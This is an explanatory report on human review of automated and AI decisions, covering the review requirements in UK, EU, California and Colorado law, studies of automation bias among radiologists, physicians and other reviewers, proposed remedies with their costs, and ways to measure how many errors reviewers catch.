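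Britain has replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Companies may make most significant decisions this way if they inform the person, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

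The British statute doesn't define meaningful involvement, so that is left partly to the ICO, which objects to spot checks and to cursory glances at rejected applicants. Ministers can also make regulations that declare whether a particular kind of involvement is meaningful. They could therefore lower the standard for a review without any evidence that reviewers or systems had improved.

### Uber and the symbolic reviewer

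Litigation over Uber drivers shows that a company may need evidence that its human review is real. Drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud sued Uber in Amsterdam. In 2021 a district court accepted Uber's explanation that its staff investigated the fraud signals and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic, because the company could not show what they had done or what they were qualified to judge.

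The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over automated decisions to block drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the Dutch on the case, Uber blocked drivers temporarily over suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently over low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) dates the conduct to between 2018 and 2022.

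*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber is appealing and considers the fine disproportionate. The company says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge a deactivation. If so, a regulator would have to ask what those people actually do, which is the harder question that the appeal court faced.

### The EU AI Act's two-person rule

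Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) says most companies have until December 2027 to comply, and complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer should be.

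Monitoring can satisfy most of Article 14, but Article 14(5) requires prior approval for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If EU or national lawmakers consider the two-person rule disproportionate, they can lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst harm.

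On the insurer's figures, if two clerks check every claim independently and either can stop it, they catch 84% of the errors, compared with 60% for one clerk. They also wrongly stop about 2% of the correct claims instead of 1%. The second clerk is worth the expense only if an error costs more than about $2,070, which a wrongful arrest easily does. But the calculation assumes independent checks, and two officers who look at the same blurred photograph and the same high-confidence match may well make the same mistake.

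### Corroboration under California's SB 947

California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 July 2027, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer who relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

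SB 947 is weak on what the reviewer may use as corroboration. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), allows the reviewer to use the data behind the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel files or witness interviews. The "or" makes this other information optional. Some advice to employers describes a stricter law. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), from a human resources consultancy, says the reviewer must use information from outside the system. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says a manager will need to look at evaluations, files, work product and interviews.

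A supervisor who is advised to dismiss a warehouse worker for too many idle minutes could confirm the number in the scanner log and approve the dismissal without learning that the scanner was broken. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) makes this objection and cites a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon told the US labour relations board that the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system. SB 947 would improve on this by requiring a supervisor to check first, but the check could be very short.

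Earlier versions of the bill required more. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, one version applied whenever an employer used an output to "assist" a decision, and it required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". A later version, according to another analysis for the Legislature, kept the investigation but applied only to employers who relied primarily on the output. The act as signed does not require an investigation. The word "corroborate" also encourages the reviewer to look for evidence that supports the output, but a wrongly accused worker needs someone to look for evidence against it.

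The act's rule on proof is stronger. Once the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor shows that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary or deactivation decision, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the output. The penalty is $500 per violation, so if a proper check takes a manager two hours and costs $100, the penalty alone deters an employer only when the chance of paying it is above 20%. The state can also seek other remedies, and CDF Labor Law mentions reinstatement as one. A union can waive the whole act in a collective agreement that protects its members in other ways.

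*California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) reports two kinds of reason that state senator Jerry McNerney gave for his bill. He said that AI systems are prone to errors, bias and misjudgments, and that AI must remain a tool controlled by humans. Better systems could fix the problems in the first reason, but the second would still apply however much AI improved. The act has no expiry date, so it fits the second reason, even if most of its supporters were thinking of the first.

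California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, set a clearer standard for reviewers than SB 947 does. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a three-part test of human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Here too, human involvement exempts a business from the rules if it passes the test.

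### Colorado's presumption that the score mattered

Colorado instead presumes that an employer who looks at a score, ranking or recommendation about a candidate before or while deciding has let it influence the decision, according to the rules quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The state's attorney general adopted these rules on 19 November 2026 for SB 26-189, which applies when an automated output "materially influences" an important decision about a person.

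The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, such as evidence that they independently reviewed substantial information other than the output and had the authority, subject expertise and reasonably necessary time to do so. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager simply picks whoever the software ranked first and considers no other information, the employer cannot rebut it.

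If the employer succeeds, the law does not apply to the tool. If the employer fails, it must give a rejected candidate an explanation within 30 days. The candidate can also ask for a person to review the decision, and the employer must finish that review within 45 days. The employer may not use AI in this second review. That ban makes sense if the candidate is owed a human judgment, but it is harder to defend if the aim is accuracy, since some reviewers would catch more errors with a good tool.

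The presumption has become broader since the summer. In the August draft, according to Seyfarth, a law firm, it applied only if the decision was also consistent with the output. In the text that Staney quotes, seeing the score is enough, and a decision that went against the output is evidence in the employer's favour. The August draft also asked the public to choose between two versions of the standard. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, employers could satisfy the second more easily with their current practices.

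Business groups objected. The US Chamber of Commerce asked the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute and to give companies at least twelve months after publication (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Employers also don't know how far the later review must go, because the statute requires it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Ogletree Deakins, an employers' law firm, raises the problem of high-volume hiring, where reconsidering 249 rejected candidates at five minutes each would take about 21 hours.

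The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Staney reports that the November rules are not yet final. A court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. For now, Colorado's rules are more useful for describing a real review than for making companies carry one out.

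### What each law requires of the reviewer

| Law | Authority | Time | Information beyond the output | Proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Power to change the decision, under the regulators' guidelines | Not specified | All relevant data, under the guidelines | The organisation must be able to show that it complied |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Involvement must be "meaningful"; the statute does not mention authority | Not specified | The statute does not mention it | The organisation must be able to show that it complied |
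| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Power to override the output and stop the system | Not specified | Knowledge of the system's limits; for biometric matches, separate checks by two people | The developer documents the oversight measures |
| California privacy rules | Power to change the decision | Not specified | Any other relevant information | Not part of the three-part test |
| California SB 947 | A finding that the output is wrong bars its use | Not specified | Optional | The employer, once the state shows that it used a system |
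| Colorado's November rules | Power to conduct an independent review | As much as is reasonably necessary | Substantial information other than the output | The employer, once it has seen the score |

Colorado's list is the best starting point for an organisation designing a review, even one with no business in Colorado. It is the only one of the six that includes time, and a reviewer without time cannot make much use of authority or a full file. The organisation can also use the list to decide what to record: what the reviewer looked at besides the output, how long they had, and whether they were free to disagree.

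How often a good reviewer disagrees with the system depends on how often the system is wrong, so Colorado's use of disagreement as evidence needs more care. Hennis goes further than Colorado and suggests that a reviewer should reach a different outcome from the system "often enough to prove the route is real". But if the insurer's software gets 0.5% of claims wrong, a clerk who catches 60% of those errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct decisions would override about 13 claims in 1,000, and 10 of those overrides would be mistakes. A company that wanted more overrides on file could get them by having the clerk override more correct decisions.

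None of the six laws sets a minimum catch rate. A company whose reviewers caught only 10% of the errors could still have a good case under most of these tests that the review was real, if it gave them authority, time and the complete file and kept perfect records. At the insurer's prices, it would be spending about $10 on each claim to save $4.

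## Why reviewers miss errors and how to design reviews that catch them

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake that even well-equipped reviewers make. In an error of omission, the machine fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too. In an error of commission, the machine gives wrong advice and the person follows it. Both count as automation bias under the standard definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software.

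Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. People did a simulated flight task, some of them with a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. People with the computer missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the computer did better at monitoring.

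In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention. A busy person gives less attention to whatever the machine already covers.

Omissions are especially hard to catch when AI drafts a text for someone to sign. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, points out that the clinician has to notice something that isn't there. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot study of 356 such notes, in which 18% left something out, 11.5% contained invented material and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. Human review can still be very useful, and *For the record* cites evidence that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes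 from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### How a careful person misses an error

Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Reviewers sometimes rely on the AI's answer instead of searching for themselves. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI wrongly cleared mammograms that showed cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so part of the failure occurred before they had judged what they saw.

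Anchoring affects reviewers who do examine the case, because they start from the number on the screen and adjust it too little. A clerk who would have valued a damaged car at $3,000 may see the software's estimate of $4,500, settle on $4,200 and think of that as a correction. Radiologists can also anchor on each other's reports. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction*, a paper on veterinary radiology, repeats the advice to read earlier reports only after interpreting the images.

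Attention also falls during long sessions. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people spent two hours watching for the occasional moments when a clock hand jumped twice its usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour.

Rare targets are easy to miss, even for someone who is rested, because people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

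Time pressure limits how much anyone can check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Reviewers lose skill more slowly, but one who can no longer do a task alone will struggle to judge an AI's answer to it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI. In colonoscopies done without AI, the endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop.

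### Radiologists and clinicians with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a score that supposedly came from an AI, then gave their own score on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

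| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are very large, but they don't directly predict what would happen in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, notes that the researchers simulated the AI. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the researchers did not compare the results with unaided reading, so it isn't clear how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. The AI was also wrong in 30% of the test cases. Real systems should be wrong less often, so readers would see fewer bad suggestions but also have less reason to distrust the AI.

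Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each check 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with AI and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and their mistakes fell from about 1,020 to 290 in 8,000 readings. In 132 of those 290 mistakes (45.5%), the clinician was right without AI but wrong after seeing an incorrect AI diagnosis. Wang and colleagues attribute these 132 mistakes to automation bias.

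That share is probably too high, because people sometimes answer differently the second time for no particular reason. In about 60 other readings, the clinician went from wrong to right even though the AI was wrong. Counting both kinds of change, in the cases that the AI got wrong, clinicians were right about 77% of the time when they worked alone and about 67% of the time when they saw its answer.

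The comparison with the AI alone matters more for deciding whether to keep a reviewer. The AI alone was right in about 91% of the readings, and clinicians with the AI did better than either the AI or clinicians alone, despite the automation bias. But the clinicians were unaware of the bias. When Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 of them afterwards, all denied that the AI had misled them.

Experience seems to help. In the knee study, clinicians without sports medicine training were far more likely than specialists to change their answers with the AI, for better or worse. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI's false alarms made readers in general more suspicious of an aneurysm, and the inexperienced ones also recommended more intensive follow-up. With only nine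 readers, though, a few individuals could account for the difference.

### Errors in language model outputs

Language models write fluently, which may make their wrong answers more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Recent experiments do show that people accept these models' errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group got the recommendations unchanged. The other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and its diagnostic scores were 14 points lower after adjustment.

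Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. Not all of that loss is automation bias, because the first group had good advice on the same cases and the second did not. Still, physicians were clearly susceptible to automation bias even after the training.

In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports. Help from the model DeepSeek-R1 did more good than harm. With it, junior physicians cut their most common error from 88 cases to 21, but 33 of their 800 readings (about 4%) changed from right to wrong, mostly where the categories were hard to tell apart.

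When software agents do the work, reviewers can also mistake a test result for proof that the work is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the defects that the checks had not caught, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

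Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said they checked a system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

### Better systems make their errors harder to notice

As an AI system becomes more reliable, reviewers tend to get worse at catching the errors it still makes. Errors become rarer, and people are more likely to miss rare things. Reviewers also have better reason to trust the system, so they search less. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, too, if developers fix the obvious ones first.

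Suppose the insurer's software from the earlier example improves and gets 0.5% of claims wrong instead of 2%, while the clerk's catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. Customers are still better off, because 3 wrong settlements per 1,000 get through instead of 8. But the clerk now stops 2 errors per 1,000 instead of 12, so the review saves $4 per claim and still costs about $10.

The break-even error rate also rises, from 0.83% to about 1.25%, because a less effective reviewer is worth paying for only when there are more errors to catch. An insurer that measured the catch rate once, when the software was poor, would therefore keep the review too long.

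The paradox matters most where the review is meant to prevent a rare disaster. The reviewer may go years without seeing an output that could cause one, and then has to recognise it among thousands of harmless ones.

### Answering first and forced pauses

There are many proposed remedies but much less evidence on whether they work. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommend remedies without evaluating them.

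The most direct defence against anchoring is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's, which also forces them to search. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this on online volunteers who judged the nutrition of meals. Other volunteers had to either wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing an answer and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

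The evidence from radiography is less encouraging. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers of X-ray images gave a diagnosis before they saw any AI feedback. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 among students. Readers abandoned correct answers they had already given. The study can't show how much worse they would have done if they hadn't answered first, because it had no such comparison group.

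Answering first also means doing much of the work that the AI was supposed to save. A reviewer could instead record a quick answer, such as "grant" or "refuse", or a range for the payment. A forced pause adds less work but gives the reviewer nothing to do, so someone with 300 cases left may spend it reading email.

### Explanations and warnings

Explanations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on people, which found that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. The paper's own experiments concern language models that audit software.

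Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports a test in which some physicians saw the part of the image that the AI had relied on, and others saw similar images from earlier cases. When the AI was right, the first group's accuracy was 92.8% and the second's was 85.3%. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was only 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively.

A clearer display doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An explanation probably helps most when it points to something the reviewer can check in seconds, such as the line in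 a medical record that a dose came from.

The evidence is stronger for warnings about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other language models, so they partly served as a second opinion.

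Wang and colleagues also showed clinicians a confidence level and a coloured bar, and told them not to rely on low-confidence answers, but the clinicians still made more mistakes. The results may differ because a rating from other models adds information about the case, whereas a system's own confidence score only describes the answer the reviewer has just read.

### Workload caps and written reasons

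A cap on cases per day should help with time pressure, and regular breaks with falling attention, but none of the experiments described here tested a cap. Reviewers may also not use the extra time. In the knee study, clinicians without sports medicine training spent an average of 16.1 seconds on a scan when working alone and 8.9 seconds with the AI. Their accuracy rose with the AI, so faster reading isn't necessarily careless. Still, halving the quota would double the payroll for the same caseload, and a manager can't assume that reviewers would check each case twice as carefully.

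If reviewers must justify overrides but not approvals, agreeing with the AI is less work. Requiring written reasons for both removes that advantage. The closest evidence is a second experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, in which students who expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation errors. Requiring written reasons may not have the same effect, because a reviewer can paste in the AI's rationale.

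A better form would have reviewers enter one relevant fact that does not appear in the AI's output, so that they at least have to look at the file. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based preselection of job applicants, found that the quality of people's decisions depended partly on how intensively they verified the AI's output.

### Practice on seeded errors

Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into scans of real bags, partly to keep screeners alert. An organisation could similarly add fake errors to the AI outputs under review and tell reviewers straight away when they miss one. If the insurer's software gets 5 claims in 1,000 wrong and the insurer adds 20 fake errors, the clerk sees 25 errors instead of 5.

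The evidence from AI review is indirect. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that an AI's citation of a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it", but it is unclear how long the effect lasts. Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they checked about 70% of AI-drafted text on average. Those who had seen errors before checked more, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. The survey can't show whether seeing errors led clinicians to check more or whether checking more led them to find more errors.

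Seeded errors have to resemble the mistakes the AI really makes, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. The organisation must remove every seeded error before it takes effect. It can use the same errors to measure the catch rate, so using them for practice takes little extra work.

### A second reviewer

European breast-screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. Two people catch more errors than one, but fewer than simple multiplication predicts, because some errors are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this old result from software engineering to AI systems that check one another. For two equally skilled reviewers who work separately, it gives

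P(both miss) = *m*² + Var(*m*)

where *m* is a reviewer's chance of missing an error, averaged over all errors, and Var(*m*) measures how much that chance varies from one error to another.

The earlier estimate that two clerks would catch 84% of the insurer's errors assumed that all errors are equally hard to catch. Suppose instead that each clerk catches 90% of the easy half of the errors and 30% of the hard half. One clerk alone still catches 60%. Two clerks together miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall, so they catch 75%. The second clerk adds 15 percentage points instead of 24, and is worth paying for only if an error costs more than about $3,300, up from about $2,070.

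This still assumes that the clerks work separately. If the second sees that the first has approved the claim, the second check is worth less. Ghanem makes the same point about a person who reads the AI's decision before forming a view. The second reviewer therefore shouldn't see the first reviewer's decision or, ideally, the AI's.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Sending people only low-confidence outputs saves work and raises the share of errors among the outputs they check. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this approach with more than 420 online volunteers and GPT-5-mini, on questions ranging from general knowledge to spotting deception. The AI alone got 68.9% right. Letting people decide the answer when the AI had low confidence raised this to 69.3%.

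There was little to gain, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI was also about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence scores were no help in finding those questions. The volunteers performed much worse than the AI overall. An experienced claims clerk might do far better, but an insurer should check that before relying on confidence scores.

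The organisation also has to decide whether reviewers should see the AI's answer in doubtful cases. Wang and colleagues reused clinicians' unaided answers to simulate hiding the AI's answer on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. They estimated that this would have reduced cases of automation bias by 41.7%, useful corrections by only 3.2% and total mistakes by 8.6%.

Hiding the AI's answers would have lowered accuracy in Xu's experiment. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people working alone got 28.4% right and the AI got 37.7%. People who saw its two most likely answers got 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, another simulation, fits both results. Hiding predictions helped when the person was better than the machine, and showing them worked better when the machine was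 better.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) studied radiologists, who sometimes have information about a patient that the AI lacks. An earlier version of the paper found that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight and ignored its overlap with what they already knew. It concluded that, unless someone can correct those mistakes, each case should usually go to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by the AI. This is a problem for approval requirements, which almost always have a person review the AI's answer.

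### What the remedies cost

The insurer's figures let us compare the remedies. The software gets 2% of claims wrong and each error costs $2,000, so raising the catch rate by one percentage point saves an average of 40 cents per claim. A minute of the clerk's time costs 80 cents, so each extra minute has to raise the catch rate by two percentage points to break even. The times in the table are assumptions for illustration.

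| Remedy | Who has tried it | Extra time per claim | Gain in catch rate needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own answer first | Online volunteers; X-ray readers, without a comparison group | 5 minutes | 10 points |
| Forced pause | Online volunteers | 30 seconds | 1 point |
| Explanation or warning | Physicians, with mixed results | 1 minute | 2 points |
| Workload cap | Nobody in these studies | 5 minutes | 10 points |
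| Written reasons for every decision | Students, in an experiment on accountability | 2 minutes | 4 points |
| Two seeded errors per 100 claims | Airport screeners; only indirect evidence for AI review | 12 seconds | 0.4 points |
| Second reviewer | Radiologists, in routine screening | 10 minutes | 25 points, counting extra wrongful refusals |
| Only the most doubtful tenth | Online volunteers; simulations | Saves 9 minutes | None; it can lose up to 22 points |

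If the software improves until it gets only 0.5% of claims wrong, an extra minute of review is worth its cost only if it raises the share of errors caught by eight percentage points. Most of these remedies would then stop being worthwhile for ordinary claims. Where an error costs $100,000, a gain of a sixth of a point per minute is still enough.

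## Measuring whether a review works

Review software usually logs overrides automatically, so the override rate is often the first figure a manager sees. On its own, it is a poor measure of a reviewer's performance. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and two reviewers each check the whole set. Both override 300 outputs, or 3%, but one could catch many more of the 200 errors than the other.

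| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs stopped | 120 | 20 |
| Correct outputs stopped | 180 | 280 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 80 | 180 |
| Catch rate | 120 / 200 = 60% | 20 / 200 = 10% |
| False rejection rate | 180 / 9,800 = 1.8% | 280 / 9,800 = 2.9% |
| Residual error rate | 80 / 9,700 = 0.8% | 180 / 9,700 = 1.9% |

Rejecting 3% of the outputs at random would stop about six of the wrong ones, so Reviewer B is only a little better than chance. In the insurance example, a wrong settlement costs $2,000 and wrongly stopping a correct one costs $200. Before counting the cost of anyone's time, Reviewer A's decisions therefore save the insurer $204,000, while Reviewer B's cost it $16,000.

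The override rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate. If the AI gets 2% of outputs wrong and a reviewer overrides 0.5%, the reviewer can't catch more than a quarter of the errors, even if every override is right. Ghanem therefore suggests comparing the override rate with the error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors is not really reviewing.

That conclusion is reliable only with enough cases. If the AI gets 0.5% of outputs wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and never rejects a correct output has about a 74% chance of going 100 cases without an override. The chance of going 2,000 cases without one is only about 1 in 400.

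Changes in the override rate are also ambiguous. If it falls from 3% to 1.5% after a software update, the AI may be making fewer errors or the reviewers may have stopped looking for them.

### Ability to spot errors and readiness to reject

A reviewer may reject few outputs because they can't spot the wrong ones, or because they want to be very sure before they reject anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these explanations. Its usual measure of the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones is

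*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false rejection rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Someone who guesses stops wrong and correct outputs at the same rate, so their *d′* is zero. Reviewer A's is about 2.3 and Reviewer B's is about 0.6.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If Reviewer B were simply stricter, B would have to stop about 3,500 correct outputs to match A's catch rate, under the standard model, which assumes bell curves of equal width for wrong and correct outputs. B needs better information, more time or more training, and perhaps reassignment to other work.

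Making Reviewer A stricter would be worthwhile if errors were expensive enough. To catch 80% of the errors instead of 60%, A would wrongly stop about 650 correct outputs instead of 180, or nearly 12 more for each extra error caught. An insurer that loses ten times as much from an error as from a wrongful refusal should therefore not make A stricter. If an error cost $20,000, the insurer should ask A to reject more outputs.

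### Seeded errors

An organisation knows where it put its seeded errors, so it can calculate what share of them a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 60 out of 100, the true catch rate for errors like those is probably between 50% and 70% (the 95% confidence interval). That is precise enough to distinguish Reviewer A from Reviewer B. If the reviewer catches 12 out of only 20, the range is about 39% to 78%, so a small team may need to collect results for several months.

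Adding 100 errors to 10,000 outputs raises the share of wrong outputs from 2% to about 3%. Since people find common errors more easily than rare ones, the added errors may improve the catch rate the organisation is trying to measure. An organisation that runs the test for a month and then stops should expect its reviewers to do somewhat worse afterwards.

A more serious problem is that seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem proposes checking this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on independently seeded errors. A ratio of 1 suggests that the seeded errors are a fair test. Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of the seeded errors, but a later investigation finds that they missed 60% of the AI's own. The ratio is 1.5, and the reviewer caught only 40% of the AI's own errors, compared with 60% of the seeded ones.

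Ghanem expects ratios above 1 when the same cases are hard for both the AI and the reviewer. No experiment backs this theoretical argument, but it supports Ghanem's advice to report results separately for each type of error and to repeat the test whenever the model changes. A clerk could be very good at spotting wrong amounts but very bad at spotting missing documents, and an average would hide that.

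Copying mistakes that the AI has made produces more realistic tests, but the organisation can copy only the errors that someone has found. The errors that everybody missed are probably the hardest to catch, and they never enter the test, so a catch rate from seeded errors is likely to be too high. To measure false rejections as well, the organisation needs to include some outputs that it knows are correct and count how many the reviewer rejects.

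### Blind second reviews

Another way to find missed errors is to have a second person decide a random sample of cases without seeing the earlier answers. The sample has to include both approved and rejected outputs. Checking only the rejections would show that 120 of Reviewer A's 300 overrides were right, but would miss all 80 errors that A approved.

Those 80 errors are spread over 9,700 approvals, so a sample of 500 would contain only about four of them. If the second reviewer found all four, the insurer would estimate a residual error rate of 0.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2%. That range includes Reviewer B's 1.9%. A sample of 2,000 would narrow the range to about 0.5% to 1.3% and, at $8 per check, would cost $16,000.

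Second reviewers also make mistakes. If someone as accurate as Reviewer A rechecked all 9,700 approvals, they would find about 48 of the 80 remaining errors, assuming they don't struggle with the same cases as A, but would also wrongly flag about 177 correct outputs. An insurer that treated all 225 flags as errors would estimate a residual error rate of 2.3%, nearly three times the true figure. It therefore needs a third person, or a panel, to settle the disagreements. Even then, 32 errors would go undetected, and Reviewer A's catch rate would appear to be 71% instead of 60%.

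In some fields, a panel's opinion is the best standard available. Many chest conditions, for example, have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients who already look ill. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists how likely each condition was for each patient, and counted a condition as present if their average estimate exceeded 50%. "Accuracy" in that study means agreement with the panel, which could be wrong.

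### Later outcomes

Sometimes later events reveal an error without a second review. For example, a patient reacts badly to a renewed prescription, or a tribunal overturns a refusal. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on a second reviewer with the same blind spots, but it may take months to arrive, and the bad outcome may have another cause.

Evidence from outcomes is also one-sided, because a rejected output never takes effect and nobody finds out what it would have done. If a physician refuses to renew a prescription, nobody can tell from the records whether the patient would have been fine on the drug. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. An organisation can partly solve it by letting a small random share of rejected outputs take effect anyway, but only where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, which rules out drugs such as blood thinners.

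### Comparing the AI, the person and the combination

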